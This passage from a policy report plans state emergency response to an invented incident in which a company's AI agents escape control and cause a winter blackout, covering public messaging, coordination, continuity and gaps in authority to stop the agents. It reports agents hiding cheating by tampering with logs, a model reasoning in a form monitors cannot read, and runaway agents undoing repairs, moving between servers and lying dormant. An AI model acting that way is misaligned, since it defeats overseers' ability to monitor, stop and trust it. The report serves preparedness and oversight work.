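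A utility call-taker would face the same task as the debaters, without their preparation. If a resident has spent ten minutes with a fake help chat that answered every question immediately, the call-taker may not be able to change the resident's mind. Emergencies differ from the experiments in some helpful ways, though. The participants were paid volunteers who discussed policy, typically for about 14 minutes, and few people will spend that long discussing a boil-water notice. Residents can also check some claims themselves, for example by looking to see whether the streetlights are on. The persuasive effect faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that would not help during a three-day incident.

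The state would do better to make its real messages easy to recognize than to rebut each forgery. It could tell residents in ordinary times which radio stations and which phone number will carry official information, and that no state office will ever ask for a password in an emergency. The state could also add a target of its own:

> Within 1 hour of learning of a forged official message, issue a correction through 3 channels that do not depend on the affected provider.

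### The rumors of November 2026

Residents can also mislead one another without a forger's direction. In the days before the November alert test, several large computer systems failed. Microsoft services had trouble from November 12 to 14, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide on November 13. Several banks had problems on November 16, as did Apple's services and the National Security Agency's internal network the next day. According to Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026), officials attributed these failures to separate technical problems. The aviation agency blamed a contractor's work on a router in Arkansas.

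FEMA had announced the test in September, and federal rules require one at least every three years. People online combined the test and the failures into a story about a secret national emergency. ABC News' *Misinformation about a FEMA test leveraged distrust in Spanish-speaking communities* (2026) describes a fabricated video in which President Trump appeared to warn of a 90-day blackout. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found more than 2,200 Spanish-language posts and articles from a single week about a worldwide outage, with over 95 million views. The content spread most widely when mainstream and clickbait outlets ran alarming headlines that their own articles often debunked.

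View counts are a poor measure of belief because one worried person can account for fifty views. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, told States Newsroom that most such theories die out. Still, the episode shows how quickly people will look for a single cause when unrelated systems fail in the same week.

FEMA could answer this rumor easily because it knew all about its own test. *Stay calm — the government is just testing the emergency alert system today* (Bressner, 2026) quotes its post: "No blackouts, no secret emergencies." A governor in the invented state couldn't say that. The blackout would be real, officials wouldn't know the cause for some hours, and the true explanation, that a company couldn't stop its own AI agents, would sound a lot like the rumor. If the governor denied at 9 a.m. that AI was involved and confirmed it at noon, people would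 have good reason to doubt the next denial.

The Spanish-language rumors also point to a problem with how the target counts people with limited English. The false claims in English mostly concerned a long nationwide blackout, while those in Spanish used real events abroad as supposed proof that a blackout was coming. If a state had translated its English correction into Spanish, its message would have counted as delivered under the target without answering the rumor its Spanish speakers had heard.

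### What to say before the cause is known

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players had to make decisions during an AI incident before they understood it. RAND ran the two-hour scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times with a different group each time. About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts, and the rest were current or former federal officials. They played the president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

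In the first turn, a cyberattack from an unknown source had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and had begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

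Two of the four groups discussed what to tell the public. They agreed that the government needed a plan for this but disagreed about what it should ask people to do. Some players wanted a kind of civil defense in which residents might destroy potentially dangerous connected machines. Others objected that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery and could make the crisis worse. A state could face a smaller version of this disagreement if a rumor spread that smart electricity meters were infected. It would be better to decide in advance that residents should leave the meters alone.

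*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. A competitor then released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download. The scenario involved misuse rather than loss of control, but the officials faced a similar problem in communicating with the public. They found specific, practical information for the people and organizations most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence.

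The word "actionable" in FEMA's target points the same way. A first message in the invented state could be useful before anyone understood the agents:

> Many homes have lost power, water or phone service because of a computer problem at a company that works for local utilities. We do not yet know when service will return. Never run a generator or a grill indoors. Fire stations are open as warming centers. Please leave your electricity meter alone. The next update is at noon on local radio.

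If the state already knows that AI agents are involved, it should add a sentence saying so. Leaving it out would avoid some alarm at first, but it would look like a cover-up within days.

### Coordinating with partners outside the state

The Operational Coordination target specifies how quickly a unified structure will be set up across the affected jurisdictions and partner organizations, and how long the community will maintain it. Oregon aims to set one up within 6 hours for 45 jurisdictions and 33 partners and maintain it for 18 months. The invented state has 38 jurisdictions and 120 partners but needs the structure for only about two weeks. Confirming that the agents have stopped takes three days, and rebuilding the computers takes 12 more if technicians start only after that. An earthquake would determine the target's duration, and AI loss of control would determine the number of partners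 only if no other hazard involved more.

FEMA's 2019 guidance counts any jurisdiction that provides aid, so if ten unaffected counties sent crews, the number of jurisdictions would rise from 38 to 48. Partner organizations can be public, private or nonprofit, and they count if they perform, plan, advise on or support the work. The guidance doesn't require them to be based in the state, but it defines the targets as covering activity inside the community's borders, so it is somewhat unclear whether an out-of-state AI company counts. The sensible choice is to count the company for its help with the state's incident and explain this interpretation in the free-text field FEMA provides for that purpose.

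Counting the company as a response resource is easier than getting it to take part. A state normally has agreements with other governments to share crews and equipment, but probably none with the companies hosting the agents. It needs to reach a company engineer who knows what the agents can do and a manager who can approve a shutdown, and both may be talking to other governors at the same time. A contract with the IT provider could at least require the provider to supply such contacts for every AI product it uses.

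The target's time limit runs from a "potential or actual incident", so the state doesn't have to wait for the blackout. In the European exercises, officials who had no agreed threshold for a national crisis spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A state can avoid this with a trigger that doesn't mention AI, such as any supplier cutting off five or more local governments or utilities on the same morning. The center can then open before anyone has proved what caused the disconnection.

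The cause still matters for later decisions. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, players who thought China was behind the attack wanted to prepare for war, while an attack by a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that players saw these responses as incompatible. A state would face a less dramatic form of this conflict. Officials who suspect a foreign government will restrict who sees the evidence, but if they think a company has lost control of its product, they will want its engineers to see as much as possible. During the hours when both explanations are possible, the person leading the response has to choose whether to restrict the evidence or share it, and the state's plan should name that person.

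Players also listed steps that made sense whatever the cause, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. A state would list more modest steps, such as cutting the supplier's access, moving to backup communications and opening shelters. The exercise is a weak guide beyond that, because its scenario was far more destructive than anything a state would enter in a THIRA. RAND also lists the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and the intelligence agencies as sources of players, and none of these runs shelters or answers 911 calls.

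### Networks and tools that responders can't trust

Under Operational Communications, the community sets targets for how quickly it will establish interoperable communications (ones that let different agencies talk to each other) across the affected jurisdictions and partners, and how long it will maintain them. The usual obstacle is incompatible radios, such as those of two fire departments. In a loss of control, the easiest way to connect 120 organizations would be a shared video call or chat service, but an AI agent with a stolen login could then follow the discussion of how to stop it.

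Players in one of the RAND groups thought that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and that an effective response would therefore need separate communications that people could trust. The invented incident is much smaller, and most public phone lines still work, but the provider's clients include telephone companies and county governments, so staff should assume that the agents can read their work email. Radios and satellite phones are better, provided the state has checked that the radio system doesn't depend on the same provider. Printed contact lists cost almost nothing. Before acting on an important order, such as an instruction to reconnect a water plant, staff could call back on a number from the printed list.

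The state might meet the standard target in ten minutes by inviting every partner to a video call. To make the measurement useful for this hazard, it could count a partner as connected only if the link does not depend on the affected provider.

The Situational Assessment target is to notify leaders and a set number of partners of the current and projected situation within a certain time, and then to repeat this on a regular cycle. FEMA made this target optional in 2019, although Situational Assessment is one of the few capabilities that loss of control could plausibly strain more than any other hazard could. Under the 2019 matrix, communities must identify gaps in the functional areas, or component skills, of all 32 capabilities, so a state that doesn't set the target can still record that it couldn't track this kind of incident.

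Projecting how the situation will develop would be the hard part. Players in the RAND exercise wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and their uncertainty pushed them toward more aggressive responses. Geologists can estimate the chance of aftershocks following an earthquake, but in an AI incident a state would have to ask the company, which might be guessing. The European officials also had to rely on the developer's account, which might have been biased, because they couldn't evaluate the model themselves. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and purchasing as leverage to get more information from developers. Once an incident has begun, a simpler precaution is to mark each line of the situation report with its source, so that the governor can tell "the company believes all agents in this region have stopped" from "our technicians checked 40 servers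 and found none running".

If a state's emergency center uses an AI system to summarize incoming reports, staff need to know which model it runs on and who hosts it. If it runs on the same model as the runaway agents, its summaries might still be accurate, but nobody could vouch for them during the incident. The company providing the model might also shut it off for every customer, and the center would lose the tool when it was busiest.

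Giving up AI altogether would have serious drawbacks. Some players in all four RAND groups argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defenses, and Hugging Face already uses AI to defend itself. The reasonable compromise is to have a second tool from a different developer on a different host and keep a few people in practice at writing the report by hand. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the concern that a misaligned AI could persuade the people checking it, though they didn't test this. They did find that people rarely notice false claims, which is reason enough to have someone compare the summary with the original reports.

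### Capabilities that apply almost unchanged

Most of the remaining response and recovery targets begin with a number of hours or days after "an incident" and don't specify the type of incident. A family whose house has fallen to 45°F needs a warm place to sleep whether ice or an AI agent cut the power, and the shelter manager will take the same steps in the same order. The table gives the targets in shortened form.

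| Core capability | What the target counts | What AI loss of control changes |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure Systems (four targets) | Customers who get water, wastewater, communications or power service back | Crews may have to restore the same system twice |
| Mass Care Services (two targets) | People and animals given shelter, food and water; people moved from shelters to temporary housing | Nothing |
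| Logistics and Supply Chain Management | People supplied with essentials such as shelter, food and water | Ordering software may be down |
| Public Health, Healthcare, and Emergency Medical Services | People assessed, treated and transferred | Hospitals may be working on paper |
| On-scene Security, Protection, and Law Enforcement | People affected whom police protect, along with responders | Little |
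| Critical Transportation (two targets) | People evacuated; miles of road cleared | Little, as the incident leaves no debris |
| Fatality Management; Fire Management; Mass Search and Rescue | Deaths, structure fires, people rescued | Nothing except the scale, which is small |
| Environmental Response/Health and Safety (two targets) | Hazardous release sites; exposed people decontaminated | Little, unless a chemical plant loses its controls |
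| Economic Recovery | Businesses reopened | Undamaged shops may be unable to take payments |
| Health and Social Services | Facilities and organizations working again | Undamaged offices may be unable to open records |
| Housing; Natural and Cultural Resources | People in long-term housing; damaged sites restored | Nothing |

A winter storm or an earthquake will set nearly all of these targets, so planners can skip the AI estimates and spend that time on coordination.

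Some of FEMA's definitions affect how a state would count people in an AI incident. The number of people requiring medical care includes patients whose illness is unrelated to the incident, so if hospitals lost their electronic records, their ordinary patients would count even if the AI agents had injured no one. The warning and police protection targets both use the number of people affected, so a state that counts everyone in a county with closed offices as affected will also be planning police protection for all of them.

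The Infrastructure Systems capability changes the most. Its targets are based on the assumption that restored service stays on. In the scenario, a utility might restore power on Wednesday and lose it again on Thursday because an AI agent undid the repair. Under FEMA's wording, the state could count those customers as restored on Wednesday. A stricter rule would count customers only when the utility can keep their service running without the affected provider.

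### Continuity

A state can meet many of these targets and still fail at its own work, such as paying benefits, issuing warrants or licensing nurses. Continuity planning covers this. Federal continuity directives require executive branch agencies to identify their essential functions and plan how to keep performing them. Under the 2017 directives, agencies should resume the most important functions within 12 hours and sustain them for up to 30 days. FEMA's 2018 Continuity Guidance Circular offers similar but nonbinding advice to states, local governments, tribes and private organizations.

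Continuity is not a core capability, but it appears within two of them. The State of Oregon asks its agencies and local governments to rate themselves from 0 to 5 on functional areas that include "Continuity Planning", under Planning, and continuity of government and essential services, under Operational Coordination. The ratings cover plans, organization, equipment, training and exercises. A state can therefore report a continuity gap in its SPR, but it can't show the size of the gap with a standard target, because no standard target counts the functions an agency could perform without its computers.

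Traditional continuity plans suit a fire or a flood, when staff can move to another building or another office can take over the work. If the problem is a cloud service or an AI system, moving doesn't help, because the same service will be unavailable or unsafe at the new site. Handing the work to another office helps only if that office uses a different service. The first step is therefore to list which essential functions depend on which services, including AI features that suppliers have added to ordinary software with little notice.

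In an illustrative case, a benefits agency has 60 staff who each approve 100 claims a day with the help of an AI system, or 6,000 in total. Working by hand, each can approve only 20, so the agency falls behind by 4,800 claims a day. After three days, 14,400 claims are waiting. If the restored system can handle 600 claims a day above the normal load, clearing them takes 24 working days. If staff have to work by hand for 15 working days, the backlog reaches 72,000 claims and takes 120 working days to clear. Some families may therefore wait months for a payment, even if the out-of-control AI agents are gone within a week.

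The agency would do better to decide which claims can't wait, perhaps emergency food aid, and prepare to process those manually than to hire enough people to do everything by hand, which would defeat the purpose of buying the AI system. It would need a recent copy of its records that the affected provider can't alter, paper or offline forms, and staff who have used them before. It might also need legal authority to pay people provisionally, say at last month's amount, and correct the sums later. Someone must have the power to order the AI system shut off, and a deputy must have it when that person is unavailable.

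The RAND players wanted the government to be able to shut down particular machines and networks instead of everything at once, but they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first or what the side effects would be. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care. Smith and colleagues present these as federal needs, but states have the same needs on a smaller scale. An official who doesn't know what will stop working has a strong reason to put off disconnecting a system. An agency could find out by turning off its AI tools for one planned day each year and recording what it couldn't do.

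## Functions that no capability or agency covers

Suppose the invented state does everything well on the Tuesday of the scenario. It opens its shelters, gets warnings to 1.5 million people, and pays benefits claims on paper. The agents still keep running, and nobody in the state government has the job of stopping them. FEMA's capabilities mostly cover what a government does for people after something has gone wrong, and much less how it deals with a cause that is still active.

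Six tasks remain that no capability or agency covers. The table lists them in the order they would arise and gives the closest core capability for each.

| Task | Nearest core capability | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize that an AI system is acting outside its operator's control | Situational Assessment | The target times how fast leaders hear the news, and assumes that somebody knows it |
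| Decide that this is an emergency | Operational Coordination | The target starts from an incident but doesn't define one |
| Compel a developer or hosting company to stop the system | Interdiction and Disruption | The target requires suspects or contraband |
| Find and remove remaining copies | Screening, Search, and Detection | The target counts people to screen |
| Act across borders | Operational Coordination | FEMA's targets cover activity inside the community |
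| Certify that the incident is over | None | Infrastructure Systems counts restored service, even if the cause is still there |

A task has an owner if an organization has both the duty and the power to do it. A fire department has both, since it must respond to fires and may force entry. In an AI incident, most of the organizations a governor might call have only the duty or only the power, or would be helping voluntarily.

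### Who could do them

| Body | Its duty | Its power |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | To report serious incidents, under a few state laws | Can stop its own systems and cut off its customers |
| Hosting company, which rents out servers | To obey court orders | Can switch off its own servers |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests AI models | None specific to an incident | None over companies, which work with it by agreement |
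| CISA | To help protect critical infrastructure and share information about threats | Can order federal civilian agencies to secure their computers, but can't order a company to shut down an AI |
| FBI | To investigate federal crimes | Can search and seize with a warrant |
| National Security Council | To advise the president and coordinate departments | None of its own over companies |
| Department of Commerce | To enforce export controls | Can restrict who may use a model |
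| California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | To review incident reports from developers | None over a running system |

CAISI and CISA are the obvious candidates for lead agency, but assigning either one the role would not be enough. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and empower it to advise senior officials and AI companies directly, so CAISI is still far from having the authority to give orders. CISA has lost more than 1,000 staff since early 2025, according to a June statement by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), who still consider it the only federal body with the expertise and relationships to lead. The statement is partisan, but its signers want CISA to have the job, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weakness.

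Assigning existing powers would settle some of the six tasks but barely touch others. The same table could suggest that the government needs no new powers, and that the president could quickly solve the problem by naming who does what. The Commerce Department has already taken AI models away from the public, judges can issue warrants and injunctions, and governors can declare an emergency over almost anything. Some expert advice points the same way. IFP wants the White House to set clear agency roles on AI, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) asked for clearer delegation two years earlier.

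### Recognizing that an AI is out of control

The developer is usually the first who could notice a loss of control, because it has the records of what its agents did. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on tests before release and on the developer's own monitoring, and that independent evaluators check little of either. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Anyone can change an open-source model and run it without monitoring.

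Witnesses made the problem sound worse at a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI" on September 30, 2026. The subcommittee that held it covers disaster management, so this is the closest Congress has come to treating the subject as FEMA's business. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that the agents in the July attack spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in a mixture of English and something people couldn't fully understand. He said there was no reliable technical solution yet for monitoring such reasoning.

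In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) objected that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI who left partly because he had lost confidence in the company. But according to METR's own account, OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered. An outside body can investigate only what the company permits, and a state has no way to investigate at all.

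Victims are also poorly placed to notice. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, told the senators that many small and midsize utilities lack the staff, money and visibility to monitor their own networks. He also described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system guided the attacker toward the utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. This supports the view that ordinary security does much to prevent such attacks, but the utility would have needed somebody watching the network to learn that an AI was involved.

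#### California's reporting law

California has given its emergency managers a formal part in this. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies that develop the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES, the state's counterpart of FEMA. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very expensive training runs reach. An incident counts if any of these is true:

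- Somebody gets at a model's weights without authorization, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading control.
- A developer or user loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
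- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Only the last can apply before anyone suffers harm, and the July attack shows how hard it would be to apply. The agents did try to deceive their developer, if Painter is right about the logs. They did so during a test, but OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking rather than deception. Whether the deception showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk is a legal question. If the attack qualified, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days of discovering it, or by August 3 counting from the July 19 alarm. If it didn't, California's law required no incident report.

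When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell "an authority" that is appropriate, which may be a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The first report does not have to go to Cal OES or to the state where people are in danger.

In the invented state, 400,000 customers are without power in freezing weather, so the 24-hour reporting rule looks certain to apply. But the law puts the duty to report on the company that developed the model. The software company whose agents escaped may only be that developer's customer, in which case neither it nor the IT provider has to report anything under this law. The developer must report once it discovers the incident, which may not happen until a journalist calls. It could satisfy the law by telling the FBI, and could file its fuller report with California, so the governor of the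 state with the blackout might not learn of the incident from either report.

Cal OES must set up the reporting channel, review what developers send, and publish a yearly anonymized summary starting in January 2027. That summary could give other states their first official count of such incidents in time for the 2028 THIRA. Cal OES may pass reports to California's governor and legislature, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", though it is unclear whether that includes agencies in other states. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a county official in the invented state could file a report, but Cal OES doesn't have to read it. Cal OES can also accept an equivalent federal reporting system in place of its own, even if California receives nothing from it.

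New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours to report an incident (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious security breaches. The 72-hour limit has the same weakness as the one in the planned federal rule on cyber incidents, because the hypothetical incident would be over by the time the report was due.

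Assigning an agency to recognize AI emergencies would help a good deal. Wasil and colleagues proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize them, and regular government interviews with developers' employees. The White House could ask CAISI to run both without a new law, though CAISI would need the staff. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA already offers companies a place to report incidents. But assigning the job to an agency cannot oblige operators of AI agents to report. Senator Andy Kim raised the same worry at the hearing, since many incidents may never become public.

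### Deciding that it is an emergency

The case for existing authority is strongest here. Under current law, a governor can declare a state emergency over a January blackout without knowing what caused it, and the declaration opens the same shelters and releases the same money whatever the cause.

The difficulty comes earlier, before the incident has consequences. Between 6:40 and 8:15 a.m., the software company knows that some agents have ignored its order, but everyone still has power. Nobody is responsible for using those 95 minutes to warn utilities not to shut down in a panic. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety frameworks don't agree on how to escalate a risk, so one company might alert its chief executive to behavior that another would log as a bug.

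The published definitions are little help to a state because they are meant for much larger events. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Chasing agents for three days and rebuilding 3,000 computers, as in the invented incident, would be expensive, but Gruetzemacher reserves the phrase for catastrophes. The incident would also fall short of California's $1 billion threshold unless property damage alone reached that amount. It could leave a sixth of the state's households without heat and still meet neither test.

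A state would do better with a trigger based on the agent's behavior, such as still acting an hour after its operator ordered it to stop. The hour is a judgment, but a generous one. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI describes a central system that can halt the output of one of its own jobs within 35 seconds of an order. A company that needs more than an hour has a problem it probably can't solve by itself.

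At the federal level, the gap is that no official has been assigned to decide whether a runaway AI system has become a national emergency. The president could give one official that job, to be done after hearing from CAISI and CISA. The National Security Council is the natural place for the discussion because it already brings the departments together. Wasil and colleagues called for a standing unit to alert national security advisers, with agreed triggers and regular drills, and noted that the National Preparedness Report of the time left out AI risk. IFP was still asking for clear roles two years later, which suggests that even an inexpensive step like assigning roles is easy to put off.

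### Compelling someone to stop it

Whom the government would have to compel depends on where the model runs. An AI agent consists of a model, which does the reasoning and usually runs in a large data center, and an ordinary program that passes the model's instructions to other computers. In the scenario, some agents keep running from servers that neither the software company nor the IT provider controls. If those servers hold only the ordinary program and send their requests to a big developer's model, the developer can end the incident by refusing the requests. If the servers also run an open-source model, each hosting company has to act separately.

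#### Developers

Developers can stop their own systems more quickly than any government could. But OpenAI's 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, which may come late. In July, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm more than a week after the attack began. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, so a large company will sometimes stop work voluntarily, at real cost. OpenAI's system can stop only its own jobs, not a copy on somebody else's computer.

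The best evidence that the government can force a developer to restrict access to its models comes from June 2026. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The government acted without a new law, and both companies complied.

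The Commerce Department's use of export controls is of limited use as a precedent for an emergency. Export controls govern who may have access to a technology, so they suit a model that a company is selling better than agents that nobody wants running. The department acted about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities, while a governor in January would have hours. The legal authority for this approach may also be weak. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that distrusts the administration, argues that Congress has not explicitly authorized the larger system of approvals, although it accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. The president's own June 2 order on AI disclaims any mandatory licensing. The administration hasn't published its framework for reviewing models, so states can't read the rules. ARI's *Coalition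 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish it.

The White House accord that AI executives signed on September 29 has no legal force. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that it makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, with layers of controls and audits. In December the White House gave six companies until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters. Audits could well make a runaway agent less likely, but they don't establish whom to call during an incident. A company that broke the accord at that point would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which has been effective before.

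The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would create the missing power. It would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their models down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do it. No law now guarantees that a developer can shut its system down, according to a supporter quoted in a press release from Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that fines would run up to $2 million a day for lacking the ability to shut down a model and $20 million a day for defying an order.

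The bill would not have covered the July attack, by the account in Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. It applies to companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model, and its orders depend on a deployed model causing catastrophic harm. OpenAI's main model in the July attack was an internal one still being tested. The bill might not cover the software company in the invented incident either, since that company is smaller. Ordering it to stop its agents would also change nothing, because it is already trying and failing to do so.

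California's law comes somewhat close to imposing a duty to stop. Large developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they respond to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company doesn't follow its own framework. A company that had promised to halt runaway agents within an hour could be fined for missing that deadline, but the fine would come months later, and a company can avoid the risk by promising less. The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so smaller developers have a duty to report but face no fine for ignoring it.

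#### Hosting companies and the courts

In the invented incident, the companies renting out the servers matter most. Suppose the last agents are on 40 servers at six hosting companies, two of them abroad. Each company can switch off its servers, and most contracts allow it to cut off a customer who is attacking others, but a governor's request does not oblige any of them to act. One night manager will act within ten minutes, while another will reasonably want a court order, since the servers may also host an innocent customer's business.

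A judge can issue the order, but existing law makes it harder to get one than if the attacker were human. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that hacking laws may be hard to apply because they require proof of intent and were written with people in mind. Even after the software company explains what happened, police may have evidence of an attack but no person who carried it out.

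Civil courts don't have that problem. A state or a utility could ask a judge for an injunction, an order to stop doing something. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology tried a version of this on September 29, when it sued OpenAI and asked a California court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Whatever the court decides, the group filed the suit more than two months after the attack.

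Ohm is the best witness for the view that existing law is enough, but only partly supports it. Ohm called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, and thinks negligence and product liability claims could succeed against AI companies. Ohm also asked Congress for strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, plans a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Liability gives a company a strong reason to prevent the next incident, but it doesn't provide a way to shut down a server during one.

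Assigning these functions would therefore solve only part of the problem. The government could name an agency to call the developers, and the June episode suggests they would listen. Hosting companies are harder to deal with, because no official has a fast and tested power to make them act when there may be no crime.

### Finding and removing the copies

The developer's records would show where its agents went until they left its systems. After that, responders have to search for copies. A full set of model weights on a rented machine is large and fairly easy to notice, but a copy might also be a short program that waits until a set time, then uses a stolen password to send requests to a model somewhere else. Canceling the password can be more effective than finding the program.

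Gruetzemacher calls this stage threat neutralization and puts it before any loosening of the emergency measures. If a state reconnects its utilities while copies of the AI remain, it faces the same emergency again. For accidental incidents, in which several systems interact in unplanned ways, disconnecting them from each other may be enough. For a system that resists, Gruetzemacher warns of dormant copies on scattered devices and of contained systems that persuade people to release them.

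The invented agents have features of both accidents and adversaries. No one meant them to do harm, and the state classifies them in its THIRA as a technological hazard, or accident, but they undo repairs and move to new servers. Responders should therefore treat them as adversarial in Gruetzemacher's sense. Planners who chose tactics based on the THIRA category would probably stop searching too soon.

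In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a judge's approval, had removed hackers' backdoors from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States. This precedent is a strong argument that the powers exist. But the FBI was investigating a crime, and the backdoors stayed in known locations. A search for an AI agent might not involve a crime, and the agent might move or be somewhere unknown.

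No agency has a duty to search, either. The FBI chooses its cases, CISA helps organizations that ask, and a hosting company has little reason to inspect 100,000 customers' servers for something it may not be able to recognize. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, which would show where a large model could be running but would do little to find the short program with the stolen password. Even an agency assigned to search would lack a reliable description of what to look for.

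### Acting across borders

The first border is the state line. The usual mutual aid agreements cover line crews, but no standard agreement covers asking another state to make a company there shut down a server. The attorney general of the invented state could call a colleague in the other state, which might work very well if they know each other.

When the servers are abroad, the federal government has to request help from other countries. Formal requests for evidence can take months, so in practice the FBI would rely on contacts with foreign police, and CISA on its foreign counterparts. These arrangements are voluntary and work best with allies.

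Gruetzemacher's framework shows what a larger incident would require. It sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and automatic kill switches, all of which a company or a state could use. Class 1 includes emergency shutdowns by regulators, cutting a national network into segments, and denying the system computing power. Class 2 measures, such as shutting down power or production or coordinating shutdowns in several countries, would cause severe collateral damage. Gruetzemacher compares the automatic measures to the trading halts triggered when a stock market falls too fast, and thinks governments could set them up now without losing much political support. The harsher measures would need authorization from national security officials.

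Gruetzemacher describes a 2025 RAND study by Vermeer of technical options for stopping a rogue AI worldwide. It considers building specialized AI to fight the rogue AI, shutting down the internet, and using an electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics. No state could order any of these, and all but perhaps the first would do more damage than the incident in the invented state.

A state still has to think about them, because a federal containment order would itself be a hazard. If the president split up a national network, the invented state might lose more services in an hour than it had lost to the agents in three days. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know people can live through it, and therefore recommends work on food, medicine and backup power. The state's continuity planning would help no matter who gives the order.

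Other governments have begun to assign some of these functions. China, unlike FEMA, has put the hazard on an official list. Zhang and colleagues report that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 names artificial intelligence security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring and prevention. A national standards committee followed with guidance for AI companies that sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels and covers the response from preparation through recovery.

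Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that much of the Chinese system concerns harmful content and ordinary security. They propose that regulators make developers commit in advance to taking particular safety measures when a model reaches dangerous abilities. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Such commitments could prevent an incident but would give a governor nothing to do during one.

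Gruetzemacher lists a 2026 study by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, on weaknesses in how the British government handles the risk of losing control of AI. The UK has one central government and a national AI security institute, but apparently it also has functions that no agency is responsible for, so American federalism can't be the whole explanation.

No one knows whether rival countries would cooperate in an incident. Several senators argued at the hearing that China wouldn't slow down if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government which controls its internet so tightly would allow rogue agents to operate in its economy. If Gallego is right, Beijing would have its own reasons to help shut down a server. The president could assign someone to find out now with few resources, but the assignment couldn't give an American official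 power over a server in another country.

### Certifying that it is over

At 6:40 a.m. on Friday, the software company says every copy has stopped. Somebody has to decide whether to believe the company, because the utilities want to reconnect to their IT provider, the counties want their computers back, and the governor wants to go on the radio.

The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the longest time symptoms normally take to appear after infection. There is no comparable limit for an AI agent, which can stay dormant for a day or a year, and nobody has proposed a standard waiting period before declaring a loss-of-control incident over.

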